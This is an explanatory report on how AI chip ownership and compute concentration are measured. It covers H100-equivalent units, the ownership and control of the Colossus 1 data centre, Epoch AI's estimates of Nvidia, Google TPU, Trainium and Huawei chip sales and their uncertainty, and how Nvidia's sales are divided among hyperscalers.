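# Who controls the world's AI chips: measuring compute concentration and judging the systemic risk

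## What to count, and what it means to control a chip

Compute concentration is the degree to which a few companies hold the world's capacity to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). That capacity, called "compute", comes from AI accelerators, or AI chips, which multiply large grids of numbers far faster than ordinary processors can. People measure the concentration for two main reasons. Some worry that if a handful of companies hold most of the chips, one failure or one decision could harm a whole economy. Others see an opportunity for policy, because a government that wants to influence AI would need to deal with only a few companies. Both arguments require estimating how much compute each company has, and the estimate depends on what counts as compute and what counts as having it.

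### The chips and the companies

The most common AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). The H100, the H200 and the newer B200 come up most often, and Nvidia also sells the B200 packaged with an ordinary processor as the GB200. Google designs its tensor processing unit (TPU) with the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon has its own chip, Trainium. AMD is Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs, while Huawei's Ascend chips go mostly to Chinese customers. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips but own no chip factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of their AI chips, and other firms build the chips into servers.

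The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest fleets of data centres: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales and ownership, they rent the chips out over the cloud, supply them to in-house laboratories such as Google DeepMind, and use them to run their own products, including the systems that pick adverts and posts for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the five companies' combined holding at over 70% of the world's compute. The next largest buyers are the neoclouds, newer and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, followed by Chinese companies, research laboratories and firms that buy chips for their own use.

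Some of the best-known AI developers own very few chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic has rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Elon Musk's xAI was the exception among independent developers because it owned most of the chips it used. Musk's rocket company SpaceX took it over in February 2026, and the business is now called SpaceXAI.

Nobody publishes a full count of AI chips and who controls them. Listed companies have to report revenue and assets in money, not in chips, and buyers have commercial reasons to hide how many chips they have and how they divide them among projects. Epoch AI therefore works from chip sellers' accounts, press reports and the parts of industry analysts' paid research that become public. It warns that the result is no substitute for the paid research.

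### Chips, operations, watts or dollars

Companies report their compute in different units. When Anthropic announced a deal with SpaceX in May 2026, it gave the new capacity in megawatts and GPUs. In the same announcement, it gave the size of its agreements with Amazon and Google in gigawatts, and of those with Microsoft and the data-centre company Fluidstack in dollars. Adding these figures together requires converting them to a common unit.

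The usual choice is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is computing capacity stated as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI takes the largest number of 8-bit operations that a chip can do per second, divides it by the figure for the H100, and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (peak of the chip ÷ peak of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so one million of them make 2.3 million H100e. A mixed fleet's total is the sum over its chip types. "8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers in the calculation. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to multiply. The speeds used here are "dense" figures. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" figure, twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip half of the numbers. Comparing one chip's sparse figure with another's dense figure therefore introduces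 an error of a factor of two.

Looking at a single site is the easiest way to see how much the choice of unit matters. xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in a former Electrolux building in Memphis, Tennessee. The table follows the construction history in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in a directory of large data centres, and separates the chips running in February 2025 from those xAI had added by July.

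| | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s | 30,000 B200s | B200s as share of site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 | 30,000 | 13% |
| Peak capacity (H100e) | 200,000 | 76,000 | 28% |
| IT power (megawatts) | 278 | 62 | 18% |
| Capital cost ($ billion) | 10.5 | 2.4 | 19% |

If the two batches had belonged to two different companies, the smaller company's share would have ranged from 13% to 28% depending on the measure used. Counting chips understates the share of whoever bought most recently. Measuring by power or cost does too, though to a lesser degree, because each new generation does more work per watt and per dollar. The power and cost figures here come partly from Epoch AI's own modelling, so the exact percentages are less reliable than their order.

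Megawatt figures are also ambiguous because they can refer to at least three quantities. Two hundred thousand chips rated at 700 watts each draw 140 megawatts. Epoch AI's figure for IT power, which covers all the computing equipment, is 278 megawatts, since servers also contain ordinary processors, memory, switches and fans. The whole facility draws still more for cooling and other building loads. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Anthropic gave its new capacity as "more than 300 megawatts" without specifying which quantity it meant, and Epoch AI had to presume it meant IT power.

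H100-equivalents (H100e) are better than the alternatives for comparing owners, but they measure how fast a chip could compute if it never had to wait for data. An H200 counts as one H100e because its arithmetic is no faster, even though its 141 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with the H100's 80, let it hold larger models. The unit also excludes 4-bit arithmetic, which the B200 does about twice as fast as 8-bit and the H100 does not support.

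H100e counts also omit networking. Chips that train a large model together exchange results continually, so a slow link or a slow type of chip holds up the rest. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had data transmission delays and mismatched chips when it connected Colossus 1 to its other data centres. If so, the site was less useful to SpaceX for training than 276,000 H100e would suggest. It may have been more useful to Anthropic, which wanted the capacity for its Claude subscribers, because answering users' requests divides easily among small groups of chips.

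Two chips with the same rating can also differ a good deal in use, because programmers have spent many years tuning their code for Nvidia's chips and far fewer tuning it for most others. Epoch AI found that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of compute in China, but warns that this finding is based on rated speed, which may not match performance in practice.

### Sold, delivered, running

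Cumulative chip sales exceed the operational stock, which is the chips that have power and are able to work. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom book revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The servers must then be delivered to a data centre and installed, and installation takes weeks or months more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and the operational stock at 12 to 16 million, depending on whether the delay between sale and operation is two quarters or one.

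The operational stock can also shrink while every chip stays where it is. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 fell from 276,000 H100e in July 2025 to 209,000 in September, after satellite images showed that some of the chillers were gone and a new electrical substation was not yet connected. Epoch had lowered its estimate of how many chips the building could power and cool. The estimate returned to its old level in November.

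### Who controls Colossus 1

Control over a chip is the power to decide what it does or to switch it off. Several parties usually have some of this power. One legally owns the chip, another may run the building, and a third may have a contract to use the machines. Lenders can have a claim on the hardware if a borrower stops paying, and the state where the chips are located can regulate or cut off all of them. In many data centres, the same company is owner, operator and user, so these distinctions hardly matter.

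On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of the capacity at Colossus 1, over 220,000 GPUs. The site's landlord, SpaceXAI, develops the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude. Musk explained the deal by saying that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a newer and larger site, Colossus 2.

SpaceX states in its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, that it owns and operates both Colossus sites, but owning a data centre doesn't necessarily mean owning every chip in it. Pau and Weinberg (2026) reported in *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* that SpaceX carried $4.5 billion of debt for a lease of AI equipment, such as chips for xAI, from the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. If any of that equipment is in Colossus 1, someone other than SpaceX may own it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the site's chip owner, but it uses "owner" informally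 and notes that outside investors share in some of xAI's data centres.

SpaceX also physically operates the chips. An operator can cut the power within minutes, whatever the contract says, and argue about damages later. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) describes the deal as providing "access", which is consistent with SpaceX keeping physical control. In a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), Musk wrote that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did things that harm humanity. Willison assumed that Musk would be the judge of that, and called it a new form of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. The post does not establish that the agreements include such a clause, and outsiders cannot check because SpaceX argued to the US securities regulator that it did not have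 to file them.

Anthropic has the right to use the chips, and so decides day to day what they compute. Under the terms in the May prospectus excerpted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, but either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The terms have since become longer and larger. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the two companies' filings, quotes Anthropic's October registration statement, which gives a total of up to $120.5 billion and fixed periods that end in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another. After those periods, either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so the earliest ordinary exit is around April 2027. SpaceX told the regulator in June that it could easily pass the capacity to other customers if Anthropic left.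 Beyond the spring of 2027, Anthropic will therefore keep its control over what the chips compute only for as long as SpaceX agrees.

Creditors have weaker and slower control, since they can act only if a borrower defaults. There is little public evidence about their claims on Colossus 1, but the financing of SpaceX's next chips shows what such claims can look like. Second Order by TKN (2026), in *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*, described a lease that SpaceX signed on 1 December 2026. Under the lease, a company managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo buys the equipment, and SpaceX pays a quarterly rent. Before the signing, Morales (2026), in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, reported that lenders wanted to be sure they could sell the chips after a default. They feared that SpaceX, which plans data centres in space, might launch the collateral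 into orbit. Under this kind of lease, SpaceX has the chips but does not own them. It can also rent them to another company, in which case the owner, operator and user are three different companies.

Governments can also control chips. Colossus 1 is in Tennessee, and both companies are American, so US federal, state and local authorities have power over the building, the landlord and the tenant. Some of that power is over the site's electricity rather than its chips. According to Willison, the site's gas turbines at first ran without Clean Air Act permits because the operator had classed them as temporary. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, reported on continuing fights over permits for the turbines behind the company's expansion. An authority that can limit a site's electricity can limit its compute, although refusing permits would not necessarily shut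 down Colossus 1, which is also connected to the grid. Control is more complicated abroad, where an American company's chips may be subject to another government's laws. Epoch AI's ownership figures do not record which country a chip is in.

SpaceX controls these chips if control means owning them or being able to shut them off, while Anthropic controls them if it means deciding what they are used for. The definition affects the statistics, because a table of owners and a table of users will list the same data center under different companies. Epoch AI's ownership data credits rented compute to the cloud company. Epoch tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 xAI had the use of 600,000 to 700,000 H100e and Anthropic a million or more. On those figures, moving Colossus 1 from xAI to Anthropic cuts xAI's compute by about two-fifths and increases Anthropic's by up to a quarter, but doesn't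 change the ownership table.

Colossus 1 is also an unusually simple case, with one owner and one user. By late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed four users of the newer site: Anthropic, SpaceXAI itself, Cursor (which makes AI tools for programmers), and the AI developer Reflection. Assigning the site's 1,475,000 H100e to users requires knowing how the four divide them, which satellite images can't show.

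### Two meanings of systemic risk

Systemic risk, in the general sense, is the risk that one failure or decision spreads so widely that it harms a whole sector or society. In finance, for example, the collapse of one bank can bring down others that lent to it. A count of chips helps somewhat in judging this risk, because it gives a rough idea of how much capacity would be lost if a particular company failed, though not of whether its customers could find replacements.

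The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk more narrowly, as a risk from individual general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It covers large-scale harm that the most capable of these models could do in the EU, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

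That threshold is a total number of operations, whereas a fleet of chips has a speed. Converting one to the other requires a length of time and an assumption about how much of their peak speed the chips reach. An H100 has a peak of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At a third of that speed, a thousand H100s would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 175 days, and the whole of Colossus 1 would do so in roughly 15 hours. A start-up that rents a thousand chips for half a year can therefore train a model that falls under the Act's presumption, while a company that uses a million chips only to rank adverts has no such model. Counting chips does not measure systemic risk in the Act's sense, and ranking companies by chips could even reverse the order found by counting their models in that class.

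## Counting the chips sold, from company accounts and the supply chain

Analysts can estimate how many AI chips a designer has sold by dividing its revenue from the chips by their average price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of chip sales explains how this works for each designer. The calculation takes the fewest steps for Nvidia and several more for Google. There is too little revenue data for Amazon and Huawei, so Epoch AI relies mostly on other evidence for them.

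### Nvidia

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, split into compute and networking. Networking covers the cables and switches that connect chips, so Epoch AI leaves it out. From February to October 2025, data-centre revenue was $131.4 billion, of which $111.0 billion was for compute. A few per cent of that came from software and cloud services, and the rest from hardware.

The next step is to split the compute revenue among chip models. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown, but its executives often tell investors roughly how a new product is selling. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia reported $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and the later B300. The next quarter, Blackwell brought in nearly 70% of compute revenue. The rest came from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H200 and the H20, a much slower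 version for the Chinese market.

Nvidia rarely publishes list prices, so Epoch AI sets a price range for each chip based on figures that journalists and analysts have reported. For 2025, the range is $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200 and $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200. At $37,000 each, the $11 billion of Blackwell sales would amount to about 300,000 chips. The count would be about 333,000 at the lowest B200 price and 262,000 at the highest.

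Prices are hard to estimate partly because Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, which also contain ordinary processors and other parts that raise its revenue per GPU. Most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72, and analysts' estimates for a rack of B200s run from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Some of that money counts as networking revenue, and some goes to the companies that assemble the racks. Epoch AI calls its final range a "somewhat unprincipled" widening of a narrower one.

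Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave figures that allow a direct check of Epoch AI's model. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted each of the two dies, or pieces of silicon, in a Blackwell package as a GPU.) The model's estimate was 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Since a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, the model's total is 10.7 million H100e, while Nvidia's figures give 11.6 million. The model was therefore about 7% too low on total capacity, though it was 15% too low on Blackwell chips.

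The Blackwell gap is too large to be a rounding error, since 2.54 million GPUs would be about 5 million dies, not 6 million. Epoch AI may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper by mistake, but that would explain only part of the gap. Taking 300,000 Hoppers out of the model frees about $8 billion, enough for a little over 200,000 of the 460,000 missing Blackwells at the model's prices. Those prices were therefore probably too high as well. The model spreads about $100 billion of revenue over 2.54 million Blackwells. Spreading it over 3 million would give an average price of about $33,000, which is at the bottom of the range for the B200 and below the range for the B300. The model's prices may be too high because it treats every Blackwell as part of a large rack system, although some customers bought cheaper versions.

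The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI got it partly by adjusting its model to agree with Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the researchers found a bug that had made their code use higher prices than they intended. Fixing it pushed the count of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's own figure, so they raised their price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it had been. The revenue figures also differ. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, while Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's accounts gives about $126 billion. Server parts, rounding and sales of a lesser chip called the L40 might account for some of the difference.

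An error of about 15%, as with Blackwell, is therefore a more realistic expectation where no company statement exists to correct the estimate. The error would probably be larger for AMD, which reports revenue from its AI chips together with revenue from ordinary server processors. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only narrow the AI chips' share of AMD's data-centre revenue to between 25% and 40%.

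### Google's TPUs

Google has mostly kept its TPUs for its own data centres, so it has no chip sales revenue comparable to Nvidia's. But Google's spending on TPUs is part of Broadcom's revenue, because Broadcom handles the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google.

Broadcom's 2025 revenue from AI chips, including networking chips, was about $20 billion. Its executives said that custom AI chips made up about 65% of this, or $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes roughly 90% of that $13 billion to Google, or about $12 billion.

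Google's share is the least certain of these numbers. The evidence was better for 2024. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on the board of Meta, which was Broadcom's other main customer for custom chips at the time, so Meta had to disclose that it had spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting this left $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. In 2025 Google's total capital spending rose by about 75%, and if its spending on TPUs grew at the same rate, it would have reached $12 billion to $13 billion. Other analysts' estimates run from $11 billion to $13 billion.

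TPUs also had no market price in those years, so Epoch AI builds one up from the manufacturing cost. It adds the cost of the logic die (the silicon that does the arithmetic), the memory, the packaging that joins them, and smaller items such as the circuit board. For the newest TPU of 2025, the v7, the total comes to between $4,600 and $5,500. Broadcom's profit margin then gives the price:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

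At a manufacturing cost of $5,000 and a margin of 60%, the price is $12,500. Broadcom doesn't publish its margin on TPUs, but Epoch AI considers anything from 50% to 65% plausible, based on Tan's remarks to investors and an analyst's estimate. That range would put the price between $10,000 and about $14,300. Uncertainty about the margin therefore matters more than uncertainty about the manufacturing cost.

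The number of chips depends heavily on which model Google bought. The table shows what $12 billion would have bought at Epoch AI's median prices if Google had spent it all on one model. Each chip's rating is capacity divided by units in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, a table of quarterly estimates from January 2026.

| TPU model | Price | Chips bought | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
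| v5e | $2,700 | 4.4 million | 0.20 | 0.9 million |
| v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 0.93 | 2.7 million |
| v7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.33 | 2.3 million |

Assuming Google bought the v6e rather than the v7 nearly triples the estimated number of chips but raises estimated total capacity by only 17%, because the two models offer similar computing power per dollar. A mistake about the mix of v6e and v7 therefore has little effect on an estimate in H100e. But the older v5e provides only about a third as much compute per dollar, so if researchers think Google was still buying it when Google had already moved to the v6e, they will badly underestimate Google's capacity.

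Epoch AI made a mistake of this kind and corrected it in January 2026. It had assumed that each TPU model gradually replaced the last, as happens with Nvidia's GPUs, but experts told it that TPU production switches quickly from one model to the next, with little overlap. The corrected estimate has the v6e starting later, in the third quarter of 2024, but becoming the dominant model by early 2025. This faster switch, along with some other changes, raised estimated TPU computing capacity by 36%, but the number of chips by only 5% and their total cost by 3%. So an estimate of Google's spending can be about right while the estimate of its compute is far off. In the revised figures, Broadcom supplied roughly 2.35 million TPUs between January and early November 2025, amounting to 2.2 million H100e, and 87% of the TPUs were v6e.

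The price of the v7 matters more from 2026 on, when that chip replaced the v6e as the main source of new TPU capacity. Most estimates are near $12,000, but one research firm put the price at $8,000. At that price, $12 billion would buy 3.5 million H100e, 50% more than the figure in the table.

Google's share of Broadcom's revenue has also become harder to work out. *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, from Fierce Network, put Broadcom's AI chip revenue for a single quarter of 2026 at $16.7 billion, not far below its total for all of 2025. By then Broadcom was also shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, and had agreed to sell TPUs directly to companies such as Anthropic, so a TPU no longer necessarily belongs to Google. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives about 800,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e. That is 65% more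 chips than in the previous quarter, and twice the compute.

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon rents out its Trainium chips rather than selling them, and its accounts don't show what it spends on making them. So Epoch AI based its first estimate, published in January 2026, on evidence about data centres. It estimated that 2.5 million Trainium2 chips had been delivered in 2024 and 2025. In February Amazon told investors that it had "1.4 million chips landed". In March Epoch AI replaced its estimate, which was 1.8 times as high, with Amazon's figure.

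Epoch AI later published a version of the data-centre calculation that shows how such an error can arise. Amazon has built two very large sites for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch estimated that the Indiana site had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips and the Mississippi site 320,000. Estimating Amazon's total from these chips requires two more numbers, both partly guesswork. The two sites held perhaps 70% to 85% of the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic used, and Anthropic used perhaps 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. Dividing by both shares gives a total of about 1.4 million chips if the shares are at the top of their ranges and about 2.5 million if they are at the bottom.

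The chips at known sites set a useful minimum, but the estimate of the total depended mostly on the two shares. According to notes in the January table, Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million. An older forecast from the supply chain came closer to Amazon's figure. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used Amazon's allocation of packaging capacity at TSMC to predict 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year. Adding the 300,000 or so that Epoch AI now assigns to 2024 gives 1.4 million. One good forecast could be luck, though, and Amazon's figure isn't exact. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the statement came five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests a margin of about 10% for these reasons.

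The correction removed about 740,000 H100e. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which Epoch AI published with the original estimate, had put the world total at more than 15 million, so the total fell by only about 5%. But Amazon keeps the Trainium chips it makes, so the whole reduction came out of its holdings. An error about an in-house chip changes a single owner's share, so it distorts measures of concentration more than an equally large error about Nvidia's sales, which would usually be spread over many buyers.

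### Checking the totals against the parts

Another way to test the estimates is to check whether the world made enough parts for that many chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its separate database of chip components covers logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Factories cut logic dies from thin discs of silicon called wafers. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit next to the logic die and supply it with data. Advanced packaging joins the two, using a TSMC process called CoWoS for nearly all high-end AI chips outside China.

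Epoch AI starts from its estimates of chips sold and moves them back by eight to ten weeks, because a factory uses the parts well before anyone sells the chip. It adds chips that companies had made but not yet sold, and then works out the parts required. For packaging, which TSMC also does on wafers, the formula is:

wafers needed = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share that survive packaging)

If 15 packages fit on a wafer and 95% of them work, a million chips need about 70,000 wafers. Supply is also estimated. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses trade-press figures of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and assumes steady growth in between. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it relies mainly on the manufacturer Micron, which estimated the whole market at $35 billion in 2025.

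By this calculation, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 87% of the packaging capacity and 90% of the HBM in 2025, but only 10% of TSMC's most advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI's earlier, simpler version of the model put the first two figures above 90% and the third at about 12%. Packaging and memory therefore limited how many chips the four companies could have made. Raising all the sales estimates by about 11% would use up the HBM, and raising them by more than about 15% would require more packaging than TSMC could provide. Logic wafers don't provide a useful limit because Apple and other companies take most of them.

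The check cannot show that the sales estimates are too low, because an underestimate would only leave more parts left over, which can also mean idle capacity or demand from companies outside the model. It is also not sensitive enough to catch a large error about a small designer. On the current figures, Amazon used about 6% of the world's HBM in 2025. The old Trainium estimate, which had nearly twice as many chips for that year, would have put Amazon's share at about 11% and the four companies' total at about 95%. That total is high but possible, so the check would not have revealed the error.

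Other results support the cost estimates behind these models. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Accounting rules value inventory at what it cost to make, so dividing the write-off by Epoch AI's estimate of an H20's manufacturing cost should give the number of stranded chips. The result was 600,000 to 700,000, the range others had reported. Epoch AI's packaging figures also agree fairly well with those of outside analysts. It estimated that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan estimated 192,000. The gap is wider for TPUs in 2025, where Epoch AI has 81,000 wafers and JP Morgan has 96,000, although JP Morgan's number covers everything Broadcom made. Analysts may rely on the same leaks and trade reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measurements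 would be.

### Huawei and other Chinese chips

Epoch AI has no useful revenue figures for Huawei, so it combines other analysts' counts, which differ widely for 2025. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 150,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 650,000 of the newer 910C. The investment firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 Ascends in total, though it may count only chips that Huawei could make without foreign parts. Epoch AI mostly followed SemiAnalysis, because its work was the most detailed, and settled on 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100e.

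Huawei's output in 2026 depends largely on memory. In the last quarter of 2024 more than a third of the world's HBM went somewhere other than the four big American designers, and Epoch AI connects this with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before US export controls took effect. In a later report on Huawei, Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 chips with a slower type of memory made in China
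- 430,000 with stockpiled HBM, or HBM smuggled in during 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 with other smuggled HBM

The total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei reportedly expected to ship. It comes to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in the same year. Even a large error about Huawei would hardly change the world total, though it would matter more for estimates within China.

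Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is unusual because it publishes the number of chips it sells. It sold 117,436 in 2025, including some cheap chips for small devices. Epoch AI estimated from revenue that about 7,000 were these cheap chips, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips for data centres. At 0.26 H100e each, they amount to fewer than 30,000 H100e.

### What a 90% interval covers

Prices, margins and product mixes are all uncertain, and Epoch AI handles most of this uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from the range that the researchers consider plausible, then calculates the number of chips. It repeats this 10,000 times, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on its component estimates. Leaving out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the results gives a 90% interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the assumptions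 are right. For the TPU v6e in the second quarter of 2025, the median is 659,000 chips and the interval runs from 512,000 to 816,000. In most cases the top of an interval is about twice the bottom, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

Nvidia's disclosure makes it possible to test whether Epoch AI's assumptions are right. For each Blackwell model in each quarter, the January table gives an upper limit that the true number should exceed only 5% of the time. These limits add up to 2.97 million chips through October 2025. If errors in different quarters were independent, a total that high would be extremely unlikely, because overestimates in some quarters would offset underestimates in others. Yet Nvidia's own figure is 3 million. Either Epoch AI's price ranges were too high or too narrow, or its split of revenue between generations was wrong, and the intervals didn't allow enough for these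 possibilities.

Errors that repeat from quarter to quarter are a problem for any such total. If four equal quarters are each uncertain by 20%, the total for the year is uncertain by about 10% when the errors are independent, but by 20% when they all come from the same mistaken price. Epoch AI's component model samples each input independently, so it also leaves out links between inputs, such as a shortage that raises memory and wafer prices at the same time.

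Simulation can't reveal a bug in the code, or a wrong belief about how production lines work, unless someone has thought to include the possibility. It also doesn't cover everything in the database. The January table had no interval for Trainium2, the estimate that turned out to be furthest from the truth. Huawei has intervals, but Epoch AI cautions in its notes against taking them too literally. The 2025 interval, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, excludes the figure of about 390,000 that Bernstein's published chip counts would give. The researchers had considered Bernstein's estimate and decided not to follow it.

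Yearly figures are usually more reliable than quarterly ones, because a mistake about timing only moves chips from one quarter to the next. In the component check, for example, the four designers' estimated use of packaging in the first quarter of 2025 was 99% of the supply, so many of the random draws implied that they had used more than existed. For all of 2025, Epoch AI puts the probability of estimated use exceeding supply at about zero for packaging and 5% for HBM.

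### The world total

Roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. The designers in Epoch AI's database sold more than 10 million of them that year. Voronoi's *Ranked* charts sales in the last quarter of 2025. It puts Nvidia at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total for the companies included, followed by Google at 976,000, AMD at 226,000, Amazon at 221,000 and Huawei at 132,000.

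The total has grown quickly since. Epoch AI found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Starting from the 4.5 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025, that rate implies about 22 million more in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to roughly 42 million by the end of September. Computing capacity also grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, and applying that rate to the September 2025 total gives about 40 million. Both totals are extrapolations, but the forecast of 23 million H100e from Nvidia for 2026 is consistent with them. Sales could speed up again with Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which had brought in no revenue by the end of July.

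These sales totals include old chips that their owners may have retired. They leave out the in-house chips of Meta and Microsoft and the products of Intel and several start-ups, which Epoch AI thinks make up less than 10% of the world's compute. They also leave out unsold chips, such as the about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock at the end of 2025 while it waited for permission to sell them to China.

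## Assigning the chips to owners

To measure concentration, researchers have to divide chip sales among the buyers. This is easy for some chips. Epoch AI assigns every TPU sold through 2025 to Google and every Trainium to Amazon, since it knows of no deliveries to outside buyers before 2026. It assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese buyers as a group. Nvidia's chips are much harder to assign because the company has a wide range of customers and rarely discloses what any one of them bought. They also make up most of the world's compute, so mistakes in dividing them can affect every large owner's share.

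### Nvidia's largest customers

Nvidia often tells investors roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest customers. For the quarters that ended in January, April and July 2025, it attributed about half to "large cloud service providers". Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which had no cloud business. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia attributed slightly over half to "hyperscalers", and its chief financial officer said these were the top five customers, which would include Meta. With Meta included, the earlier figure would have been about 60%, so the share fell.

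Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates to divide this revenue among the companies. Bloomberg estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia counted chips instead, and estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta. Epoch AI averages and rounds these estimates. It then divides them by 0.88, because data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and the hyperscalers presumably buy little from Nvidia besides data-centre products. Microsoft's 19% of total revenue becomes just over 21% of data-centre revenue.

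Nvidia's sales have grown so fast that each company's share from 2024 could easily be out of date. The shares can be checked against capital spending, which the companies report every quarter. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025 was a little under $200 billion. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, it would have spent about $21 billion on Nvidia hardware, or 30% of its $72 billion in capital spending. That fraction would have been smaller than in 2024, even though AI was presumably driving the growth in Meta's spending. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%, which brings the fraction to 35%. The case for the increase isn't strong, though, because Epoch AI got 11% again when it estimated Meta's purchases from its capital spending. The same calculation gave 18% for Microsoft, but Epoch AI left Microsoft's share at 21%.

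The test works for Microsoft and Meta because both get most of their AI compute from Nvidia. Google spent about $90 billion in 2025, but $12 billion to $13 billion went on TPUs and probably several times as much on the data centres built around them. Amazon spent more than any other hyperscaler, but a large minority went on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. For these two companies, Epoch AI relies more on press reports of orders. In January 2025 The Information reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, with each order equal to about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year. Customers delayed or cancelled some of these orders after the racks overheated, but they presumably bought other Nvidia chips too. Epoch AI settled on about 9% each for Google and Amazon.

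Oracle gets less attention from analysts. It spent about half as much as Meta in the year to November 2025, which would suggest a share of 6%. But Oracle leases its data centres, so nearly all of its capital spending goes to equipment, and Epoch AI therefore raised the estimate to 7% or 8%.

The last step is to make the shares consistent. Their total has to agree with Nvidia's statement for each quarter, and purchases by Microsoft, Meta and Oracle should be in a ratio of roughly 3:2:1, like their capital spending. The table gives the results as shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

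| Company | Analysts' estimates, 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
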